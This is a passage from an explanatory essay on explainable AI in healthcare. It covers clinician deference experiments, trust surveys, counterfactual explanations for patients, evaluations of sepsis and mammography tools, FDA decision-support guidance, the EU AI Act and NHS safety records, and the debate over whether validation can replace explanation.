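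The studies also differed in **order of presentation**. The main dermatology results come from people who committed to an answer before they saw the AI's output. The radiologists gave only one answer per case, so they had no recorded first answer to defend. Xu and colleagues also tested the reverse order, showing some participants the AI's output from the start and asking them to reconsider after it disappeared. Final accuracy was about the same in either order, but among physicians given written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first.

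The evidence for having clinicians decide first is less clear than Xu and colleagues say, because the measure of deference is flawed and the increase among lay users was not significant after adjustment. The abstract of *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, by contrast, reports greater benefits when clinicians see the case and the AI's output together. Both findings could be true. Seeing the output from the start may raise average accuracy when the AI is usually right, but also make clinicians more likely to accept its errors.

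The most serious difficulty for the radiology result is that the model's accuracy varied with the format of its answer. GPT-4 was right about 15 of the 20 cases when it gave a single diagnosis with little or no rationale, about 13 when it ranked five diagnoses, and about 16 when it reasoned step by step. The radiologists' gains followed the same order. If they had always accepted the advice, the one extra correct case would have accounted for 5 of the 7.2 percentage points between step-by-step reasoning and the plain diagnosis. They did not always accept it, so its contribution was probably smaller.

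The difference in accuracy also complicates the result on selective trust. GPT-4 was wrong about four cases in the step-by-step format and seven in the ranked format, counting only its top diagnosis. If the errors in the step-by-step format were easier to spot, radiologists would have rejected them more often even without reading the reasoning. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the same classifier's predictions in every format. Repeating the radiology experiment with the same diagnosis for each case in every format, right or wrong, would show how much of the gain came from the reasoning.

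## Surveys of what clinicians and patients trust

Counting mistakes takes many readers and many cases, so researchers often ask people what they think of an explanation instead. They collect ratings, ask for responses to imaginary situations (vignettes) or hold interviews. The answers show which explanations people prefer, whether they feel they understand them and how much trust they report. These answers, like radiologists' approval of a heatmap, can't establish that an explanation is faithful or useful.

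### What the questions measure

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists questions that researchers have used to measure trust. For example, they have asked respondents "Do you trust the AI assistance?" and whether the explanation adds to their trust in the predictions. A clinician could answer yes to both questions even if the tool were faulty.

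Survey answers also depend on how an explanation is presented. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), members of the public and medical students rated explanations of QCancer, a tool that predicts cancer risk. They reported understanding a simple attribution method better than SHAP and trusting it more. But SHAP always appeared as a chart, while the simple method appeared as a chart or as text, and only the text version was rated higher than the SHAP chart. The participants seem to have preferred text, whichever method produced the scores.

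Trust also tends to rise with the feeling of understanding. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated visual explanations with and without a language model's account of them. The accounts raised both perceived understanding and perceived trust. Almost all of the effect on trust (0.239 of 0.255) was statistically associated with the rise in perceived understanding, though the design could not establish that one caused the other. People can also feel that they understand something when they don't, as a reader of the "opacity with fever" rationale might.

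### A vignette study of 275 professionals

Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, asked 275 Spanish healthcare professionals to evaluate 16 scenarios involving clinical AI. The scenarios varied three "outcome signals" (the system's accuracy, the timing of the intervention and the patient's prognosis) and five "process signals" (explainability, a familiar interface, agreement within the team, supervision and personalisation).

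The analysis treats each rating roughly as a sum:

rating = personal baseline + β₁ × (signal 1) + β₂ × (signal 2) + …

Each coefficient β is the average change in the rating when one signal changes by one unit and the others stay the same. If an unexplained system counts as 0 and an explained one as 1, a coefficient of 0.63 means explained systems were rated 0.63 higher on average.

| Signal | Coefficient |
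|---|---|
| Familiar interface | 0.71 |
| Team consensus | 0.64 |
| Explainability | 0.63 |
| Stated accuracy | 0.10 |

Explainability had about six times the effect of stated accuracy. The five process signals together made up 80.3% of the total effect, and the three outcome signals made up the rest. On average, a process signal had about two and a half times the effect of an outcome signal.

The coefficient for accuracy depends on which accuracies the scenarios compared, so its small size doesn't mean that clinicians would accept an inaccurate tool. They might see little difference between 88% and 93% but a great deal between 55% and 93%. If everyone rated the same 16 scenarios, the data also could not separate the effects of all 28 possible pairs of signals. The pairing of explanation with accuracy is especially important here because it would show whether an explanation raises trust in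 a poor tool as much as in a good one.

Ríos-Díaz concludes that clinicians treat AI systems as agents whose trustworthiness needs social as well as technical validation. Relying on colleagues may also be a sensible way to judge accuracy. A tool's published accuracy may not hold at a new site, as happened when DeepMind's retinal system was used on images from another manufacturer's scanner. Colleagues who have used the tool locally may know about such a problem before anyone publishes it.

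### Why ratings may not predict conduct

A vignette can tell participants that a system is explainable without making them interpret an explanation. Participants also have no patient waiting and no decision to defend afterwards. Rating 16 scenarios that differ in the same few respects may draw their attention to details that a busy clinician would overlook. In *Trust in Clinical AI*, Browne and colleagues make the related criticism that studies tend to examine one clinician with a prototype and leave out the organisation around them.

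Surveys show that some clinicians use AI despite reporting little trust in it. Healio's *New Study Finds AI Adoption Accelerating Among Health Care Providers* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 600 American professionals. Of these, 34% had low or very low trust in AI, and 44% of that group still used it at work at least occasionally. Healio has a commercial interest in the subject because it offers professionals its own AI tool, but a survey by the publisher Elsevier of 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries found a similar pattern. Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* reports that 49% of them used AI tools for work, while only 37% called such tools trustworthy.

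These clinicians may be consistent, since someone who distrusts AI can reasonably use it to draft notes that she will check. Given these figures, a hospital can't infer from a trust score how often staff will use a tool or how carefully they will check its output.

### Surveys that rank accuracy higher

Other surveys differ from the Spanish study on accuracy. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, describes one in which 3,000 American adults imagined that an AI system had diagnosed a rash. They compared two versions of the visit and chose the one they trusted more. The versions differed in whether a clinician was present, how well the system performed relative to clinicians, whether respected organisations had vetted it, and its training data. Accuracy mattered most, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026), while a clinician's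 presence made people 18.4% more likely to choose a visit.

The difference between patients and professionals can't fully explain the disagreement. Infobae's *Uno de cada cinco españoles ha acudido al médico* (2026) describes a survey of 4,700 people in Spain in which presenting AI as more accurate than doctors did not increase acceptance, but guaranteeing professional supervision did. In the questionnaire that Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez gave to 41 healthcare professionals for *Towards HCXAI*, clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as reasons for trust. That sample was small and came mainly from one Spanish region, and Cadena-Yanez and colleagues acknowledge that people already interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

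The difference is probably due in part to the method. When asked directly about their priorities, professionals may give the answer they think they should. In a scenario, the question is less obvious because it is mixed in with other details. "Better than a specialist" is also easier to judge than a percentage alone. Because the ranking changes with the question, a single survey can't establish how much an explanation matters to trust.

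### What clinicians ask for in interviews

Interviews involve too few people to measure how common a view is, but they can show why people hold it. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on an output within their existing work, and what they needed to know varied with their role. In the case of the woman with the cough, clinicians would probably find "repeat the film, because this one is rotated" more useful than a list of Shapley values.

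Rahman and colleagues (2026) interviewed clinicians for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. A nurse saw less need for a complex explanation when a tool assigns beds than when it distinguishes pneumonia from chronic lung disease. Another thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations are critical for establishing trust at first but matter less as clinicians use a tool and learn how useful it is.

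One doctor in the study preferred an explanation because "it fits with my ground truth". This is a judgment of plausibility, and a doctor who judged heatmaps this way might reject one that correctly showed the model relying on the bedside marker. Another doctor said that a plausible explanation would make him rethink his view. An explanation could therefore change a diagnosis without anyone knowing whether it was faithful to the model.

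Clinicians also want help with responsibility. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) recommends accompanying the AI's recommendation with contextual information that helps physicians manage legal risk. This information could be useful even if it revealed nothing about how the model reached its answer.

### Counterfactual explanations and the patient

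Physicians and patients may want different explanations. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026), a news article, reports a study in which physicians and patient proxies (people standing in for patients) considered clinical scenarios. Both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, but the patient proxies reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual ones.

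A mechanistic explanation in medicine usually describes the disease, for example "infection has filled part of the lung with fluid, which looks hazy on the film". A counterfactual explanation describes how the system's output would have differed if some inputs had been different. *Imaginative Thought*, a work on the psychology of counterfactual reasoning, gives the example of a bank customer who learns that she would have received a loan if she had asked for $2,000 less.

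To find a counterfactual, software typically searches for the smallest change to the patient's data that alters the model's result. If M is the model and x is the data, it looks for the x′ closest to x for which M(x′) ≠ M(x).

Suppose an invented tool estimates the risk of an emergency hospital admission. It adds 2.5 percentage points for each medicine a patient takes and 0.5 for each year of age over 60, and it flags anyone above 20%. A man of 80 who takes eight medicines scores 20 + 10 = 30%, so the tool flags him. It could truthfully display either of these explanations:

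- "If you took four medicines instead of eight, you would not have been flagged."
- "If you were 60 instead of 80, you would not have been flagged."

Each change brings the score down to exactly 20%, which an engineer can confirm by running the model again, so both statements are faithful to the model. But the statement about medicines describes only how the program behaves, and the man may take it as medical advice and stop four of his medicines. The tool counts medicines because people with more illnesses usually take more. Stopping his heart tablets would lower his score while probably making an emergency more likely.

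Nobody would mistake the statement about age for advice. The tool displays either that statement or the one about medicines, depending on how its developers choose to compare four medicines with 20 years. *Imaginative Thought* reports that several hundred algorithms for generating counterfactuals already exist.

Patients may like counterfactual explanations partly because they seem to suggest an action, which would also make them easy to misread. A safer display would add that the explanation describes the tool's calculation and that patients should not change their medicines because of it. A satisfaction rating can't show whether patients have understood this, so it would be better to ask them what they plan to do with their medicines.

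### Receiving an explanation and being able to use it

*The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026), a news and perspectives article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, describes this gap with a hypothetical case. An AI system marks a nodule on a lung scan and gives it an 87% probability of being cancer. The radiologist also gets a heatmap. When her patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, she realises that she can report the conclusion but not the reason.

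Even a radiologist who knew the reason might struggle to explain it to a patient. Ankolekar cites research in which between 22% and 58% of EU citizens reported difficulty accessing, understanding, appraising and applying the health information they need. Many highly educated people also have trouble with medical statistics. More technical detail is unlikely to help, because an overloaded patient may stop engaging with the explanation and defer to the doctor.

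Ankolekar suggests telling patients what the system recommends and for which decision, how confident it is and what that means in practice, where it performs poorly, and what the alternatives are. Researchers could then measure success by whether patients can answer these questions after the appointment. This would test comprehension, which most ratings do not. However, if the explanation was unfaithful to how the system works, a patient could pass and still hold a false belief about it.

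*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that patients should be able to distinguish the algorithm's estimate from the clinician's final recommendation. This distinction matters to patients. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found that potential patients trusted a physician's decision less when an AI had already suggested a diagnosis than when it had supplied only extra analyses or images. Some feared that a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor, a reasonable concern given the mammogram experiment on automation bias.

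Some patients may never learn that AI was used in their care. One physician interviewed for *It's still 100% on me* (2026) preferred not to mention an AI tool because mentioning it might suggest he was "no better than the computer I sit in front of". In the survey of 4,700 people that Infobae describes, 86.8% said patients should be told when their care involves AI.

### When an explanation raises trust regardless

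Trust ratings are limited evidence of quality because an explanation does not have to be good to raise them. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* cites research suggesting that well-designed explanations may partly make up for the trust a system loses by being unreliable. *Not someone, but something* (2025) describes a study in which people trusted an AI more after it made a mistake if they were given a plausible reason for it. A vendor could therefore improve its ratings by reducing errors or by explaining them more persuasively, and the ratings would not show which it had done.

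The same essay mentions a clinical study in which detailed visual explanations increased neither trust nor satisfaction. That result is no more informative about faithfulness, since an accurate explanation may also fail to increase trust. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that almost all types of explanation affect how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but don't necessarily help them tell right advice from wrong.

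Researchers can learn more by recording trust and correctness together. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) recorded both for two versions of a language-model system, counting an answer as trusted if physicians ranked it highest for reliance.

| Across 315 cases | Basic version | Agentic version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, trusted | 67 | 49 |
| Right answer, not trusted | 37 | 5 |
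| Total mismatches | 104 | 54 |

The agentic version did better because physicians' trust matched correctness more often, which an average trust rating could not have shown. Physicians still trusted 49 wrong answers. The rankings record what physicians said they would rely on, not how they treated patients.

Vendors and researchers can easily present approval of an explanation as validation. *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026) surveyed 14 clinicians about explanations of risk in pregnancy and summarised their preferences, trust levels and clarity ratings as "clinician validation results". Those ratings could help developers choose a display that clinicians find clear, but they don't establish whether the explanation accurately describes the model.

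A hospital that receives such results could ask for a control in which some clinicians see the tool's real heatmaps and others see equally tidy heatmaps unrelated to the classifier, such as Qiu's maps of unusual-looking patches. If both groups reported the same trust, the vendor could not use that trust as proof that its explanations were good.

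## Explanations in clinical use and in law

Hospitals already use tools that show staff an explanation beside an alert or a score. Evaluations of these tools usually measure how well the whole tool works, so they don't show whether the explanation contributed anything.

### A sepsis alert and a mammography product

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that repeatedly recalculates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Clinicians see a score and can open a list of the measurements that contributed most to it. Wong and colleagues (2021) compared the scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. Epic has since revised the model.

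The list of measurements would probably have done little about either kind of error. When the model misses a patient, there is no alert, so nobody has a reason to open the list. On a false alarm, the list might show a fast heart rate and a high white cell count, which many very ill patients without sepsis also have. Wong and colleagues worked from records and did not test how clinicians responded to the list.

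A Swedish trial of breast screening provides stronger evidence about a radiology product. Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 80,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with a commercial AI product. The product scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on those with high scores. Most mammograms then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two. In the 2023 results, screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 with standard screening, and required 44% fewer readings.

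The trial tested the scores, the marks and the new division of work together, so it can't show how much the marks helped. Neither evaluation isolated the effect of the explanation. A hospital could measure that effect by showing staff on some wards the alert with its list of measurements and staff on other wards the alert alone. Until someone does, the best evidence comes from experiments with readers, including the one in which heatmaps did not protect clinicians from biased models.

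Explanation methods have a clearer record as tools for auditors. In an interview with UW News, the computer scientist Su-In Lee describes her team's audit of five dermatology systems, which she says anyone can easily get through an app store. The systems were frequently inaccurate, and a new explanation technique helped the team find out why. Lee also worked on the study that exposed shortcuts in the COVID-19 models. In both cases, specialists had time to investigate many images, whereas a clinician usually has only one image and little time to study it.

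### When an explanation exempts software from device rules

In the United States, an explanation can help determine whether a program counts as a medical device at all. Congress exempted some decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and FDA interprets the exemption in its guidance of January 2026. To qualify, software must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
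2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The radiograph tool in the constructed case cannot qualify because it analyses an image, and even a perfectly faithful heatmap would not change that. The statute excludes software that analyses images. FDA applies this exclusion to scans, skin photographs and pathology slides, and to pictures taken for another purpose if software analyses them for a medical one.

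The boundary depends on what the software receives. FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Similarly, a radiologist's report is medical information, but the film is an image. A program that listed possible diagnoses based on the woman's radiology report, temperature and blood tests could therefore qualify, while the tool that read her film for the cough could not.

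Urgent decisions are another obstacle to exemption. FDA reasons that a professional with little time is unlikely to review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias increases in urgent situations. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack may be exempt, but one that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours is not. Sepsis alarms remain devices for the same reason, and listing the contributing measurements cannot exempt them. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the new guidance moved this limit from the condition about recommendations to the one about independent review. The law firm adds that FDA has still not clarified when a decision is "time critical".

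FDA also now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Previously, as the law firm Hooper Lundy notes, exempt software could only provide a list of options. Clinicians may therefore lose a reminder of the alternatives, though a ranked list made readers more likely to follow wrong advice in the radiology experiment with GPT-4.

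### What FDA wants clinicians to see

To meet the condition about independent review, FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients;
- the inputs it needs, why they matter, and how staff should obtain them;
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested it, including the data they used and the groups for which performance is untested or varies widely;
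- the relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

Developers can put most of this in the documentation, but FDA wants the information about the individual patient in the software's output. It also advises developers to avoid overloading users and to put the information most relevant to the decision first.

In one of FDA's examples, software lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease. It shows how the patient's data match the criteria in a practice guideline and reports any expected information that is missing from the record. This software resembles the points tool for pneumonia because the clinician can follow the criteria it applies.

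In another example, software recommends follow-up after a mammogram, using the radiologist's report and the rest of the patient's record. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, and its documentation states its purpose and users. FDA still classes it as a device because the software does not adequately disclose its inputs and the documentation lacks details such as how breast density and ethnicity were distributed in the data. Clinicians also can't find out which "key variables" influenced a recommendation.

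If a program fails the condition, FDA can regulate it as a device and examine its safety and effectiveness, but the program is not banned. For exempt software, the law relies instead on professionals to check each recommendation, so the quality of the explanation matters more.

### Whether an unfaithful rationale could qualify

FDA's complaint about undisclosed "key variables" suggests that it expects a faithful explanation, since a list of variables the software did not use would not answer the complaint. But the main text of the guidance describes no test of whether a displayed variable influenced the output. It says that developers may sometimes need usability testing, which would show whether clinicians can understand and use the display.

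Suppose a program reads a patient's record and recommends whether to admit her with pneumonia. It displays her age, her temperature and a passage from a guideline as its reasons, but its recommendation depends mainly on which clinic referred her, because one clinic sends sicker patients. Doctors in a usability test could find the guideline, check the temperature and correctly repeat the stated reasons, so the display would pass. An engineer who changed the temperature and then the clinic's name would find that the recommendation depends mainly on the clinic.

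The statute refers to the basis for the software's recommendations, and a doctor who checks the patient's age and temperature against the guideline has reviewed a different basis. The program's developer could reasonably argue, as with citations, that the display still serves the purpose of the rule, because this doctor can reach her own judgement without relying primarily on the software. But the argument assumes that she will check the reasons, and lay users in the melanoma experiment followed wrong advice more often when it came with a written explanation.

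An unfaithful rationale could therefore pass the process that FDA describes, although such a rationale fits poorly with the statute's wording. FDA could reduce this risk by recommending that developers alter each displayed variable and report how often the software's recommendation changes. Developers would need to alter variables together as well as one at a time.

### What the EU AI Act requires

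The European Union regulates medical devices under separate laws, and its AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. According to guidance from MDCG (2025), the EU's coordination group for medical devices, the high-risk category includes AI devices in Class IIa and above, which covers most diagnostic software. The category excludes devices that a hospital makes for its own use.

*Article 13* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers to make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. The article's wording does not require a heatmap or a list of feature scores. For the radiograph tool, a calibrated probability might be more useful to a hospital for interpreting the output than a heatmap.

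The Act also requires human oversight. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming this bias in legislation. Awareness may not be enough to prevent the bias, since wrong advice lowered the accuracy even of physicians trained in AI.

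Patients have a more limited right. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer to explain a decision based on certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider that it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

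This right applies only to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. Most medical devices are high-risk under a different part of the Act, so the woman with the cough could not use this right to demand an explanation of her pneumonia score. Annex III does include systems for triaging emergency patients. If such a system had given her low priority and harmed her by delaying her care, she might have a claim.

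Even then, the hospital would have to explain its decision rather than the model's calculations. It could tell her that the system gave her a low priority and that a nurse reviewed the ranking, and explain why the nurse accepted it. The right also applies only if no other EU law provides it. According to an opinion published by AlgoSoc, this condition gives priority to the EU's data protection law, whose provisions concern decisions based solely on automated processing.

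*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the main duties and took effect on 27 July 2026. The industry federation FEDIL lists the old and new deadlines.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

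White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) points out that the delay applies only to Chapter III of the Act, which contains the duties on transparency and human oversight. The patient's right to an explanation is in Chapter IX. When that right starts to apply in practice is less clear, because the right depends on the high-risk category, which Chapter III defines.

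The duties for medical devices could also change before 2028. White & Case reports that the Commission can now limit the AI Act's application where other product laws contain equivalent requirements for AI. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to another section of the Act's list of product laws. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) describes the proposal as a way to ease compliance for manufacturers.

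### A proposal for NHS safety files

England's National Health Service (NHS) requires safety records for health software under the standards DCB0129 and DCB0160. Manufacturers and hospitals keep a hazard log, which lists possible harms and the measures against them, and a safety case, which is the argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. The standards are based on the assumption that software behaves predictably, and they do not define what evidence an AI system should provide about how it reaches its results.

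*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes adding explanation outputs to these existing records at five points: identifying hazards, validating the system, evaluating it with clinicians, justifying its release, and monitoring it afterwards. In the paper's example, average SHAP scores suggest that a simulated sepsis model gives too much weight to age and white cell count and too little to lactate and breathing rate. The safety team records a risk of missing unusual cases, and the developers add data and retrain the model. They check that the new scores are more balanced and that explanations of individual predictions match expected clinical reasoning. After release, the scores are audited regularly for changes.

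The hazard log is a good place for such findings, because a suspicious score leads to an investigation. Testing the simulated model on patients with high lactate but a normal white cell count would show directly whether it misses them. The proposal is weaker when it uses explanations as evidence that a model is safe. Scores that match clinical reasoning may still be unfaithful, and odd-looking scores may come from a sound model, as in the blood-pressure example. Monitoring could also produce false alarms, because retraining alone can change the scores.

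Gigiu partly anticipates these objections by treating explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive" and requiring separate tests of performance, bias and safety. The proposal comes from one independent researcher, and its only worked example is a simulation. It also accepts summaries of a language model's written reasoning as evidence, so a safety team should first test whether that reasoning affects the answer.

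### The case for relying on validation

Legal duties to explain are based on the assumption that clinicians need explanations, which some researchers dispute. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review, examined 34 publications that argue for or against the need for explainability. It found no consensus and no trend over six years.

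The best-known argument against the need for explanations compares AI with medicines. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they help patients. The ethicist Alex John London made this comparison in 2019, and Ghassemi and colleagues developed it in 2021. Ghassemi and colleagues want developers to validate systems in as many populations as possible, and to show that patients' outcomes improve and that marginalised groups do not suffer disproportionate harm. They accept that explanations can help developers, but they don't think a heatmap can justify relying on an individual result, because a clinician will probably assume that the model used whatever she finds important in the highlighted area.

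This argument is strong because a good trial measures the outcomes patients care about and counts every error, whatever the cause. If a model relies on a shortcut that fails in some hospitals, testing it in those hospitals will reveal the failure even if nobody can explain it.

But the comparison with drugs has limits. Unlike a tablet, which contains the same molecule in every hospital, a model receives input that varies with the scanner, the staff and the patients. DeepMind's retinal system became unreliable when used with another manufacturer's scanner. Much of the evidence for medical AI also comes from existing records instead of randomised trials. Supporters of validation can reply that both problems call for more and better validation. According to the review, a clinician can also compare her patient with the people in the training data, as she would for a drug trial. But that comparison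 would not reveal a bedside marker, because a table of patients' ages and ethnicities does not record what is marked in the corners of their films.

The review also argues mathematically that the best explainable model cannot be more accurate than the best model overall, because explainable models are a subset of all possible models. This is true, but requiring explainability may not reduce accuracy, and it didn't in the retinal and knee studies. The argument also doesn't apply to post hoc explanations, which leave the predictions unchanged.

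### The case for giving clinicians reasons

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, argues that validation is not always enough. Evidence-based medicine requires clinicians to combine research evidence with their own expertise and the patient's values. When a patient shares in the decision, the clinician and patient have to discuss the reasons for each option. Holm uses an example from Bjerring and Busch, in which an AI ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. The doctor can tell her that the system is accurate and what the side effects are, but not why the system ranks this treatment above the others. Holm thinks this is too little information for such a decision.

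Validation measures a system's average accuracy, but a clinician has to decide about one patient. Suppose the recommendation depends on a genetic mutation that someone entered in the patient's record by mistake. The system's validated accuracy would not reveal the mistake, but a doctor who sees the mutation listed as a reason can correct the record and run the system again.

The review replies that patients already consent to treatment without such reasons. Some diseases have no known cause, and doctors reach some diagnoses only by ruling out the alternatives. The review also argues that a doctor with other knowledge about the treatment can use it to explain her plan without the AI's reasons, while a doctor without that knowledge can't judge the AI's reasons anyway.

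This dilemma leaves out the case of the mistaken mutation, where the doctor may not know enough to rank the treatments but can still recognise that one of the stated facts is wrong. The review's reply is stronger against the claim that the patient needs to know how the model reached its ranking. She may care more about how many women like her survive with each treatment, and she could learn that from good outcome data without any explanation of the model.

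Holm's position also depends on explanations being accurate enough to use. Critics object that post hoc explanations give reasons the model may not have used. Holm answers that scientists explain the behaviour of real gases with the ideal gas law, which is also a simplification. But physicists know when that law becomes inaccurate, such as at high pressure, and nobody knows this about heatmaps for each disease and scanner. Holm accepts that developers still have to produce explanations that are accurate enough. If the system in the breast cancer example listed a mutation that it had not used, correcting the record would leave the recommendation unchanged, and the doctor might wrongly conclude that the recommendation was sound.

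Responsibility is another reason to want explanations. Chanwoo Kim, one of Lee's co-authors, told UW News that clinicians must be able to explain a model's predictions because they are ultimately responsible for the patient. According to the review, some writers fear that doctors will be liable for a black box's errors but unable to justify overruling it. Others reply that doctors routinely use MRI scanners without being able to explain how they work. A doctor can also justify overruling the pneumonia score by pointing to the raised diaphragm, even without an explanation from the tool.

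Holm accepts that validated accuracy can sometimes justify relying on an AI's output without an explanation. His main argument concerns decisions that clinicians share with patients. In the emergency department, a clinician might reasonably use a well-validated pneumonia score without an explanation to decide whose film to read first. If the score later became a reason to offer the woman an invasive test, she could ask why she needed it, and Holm's argument would apply.
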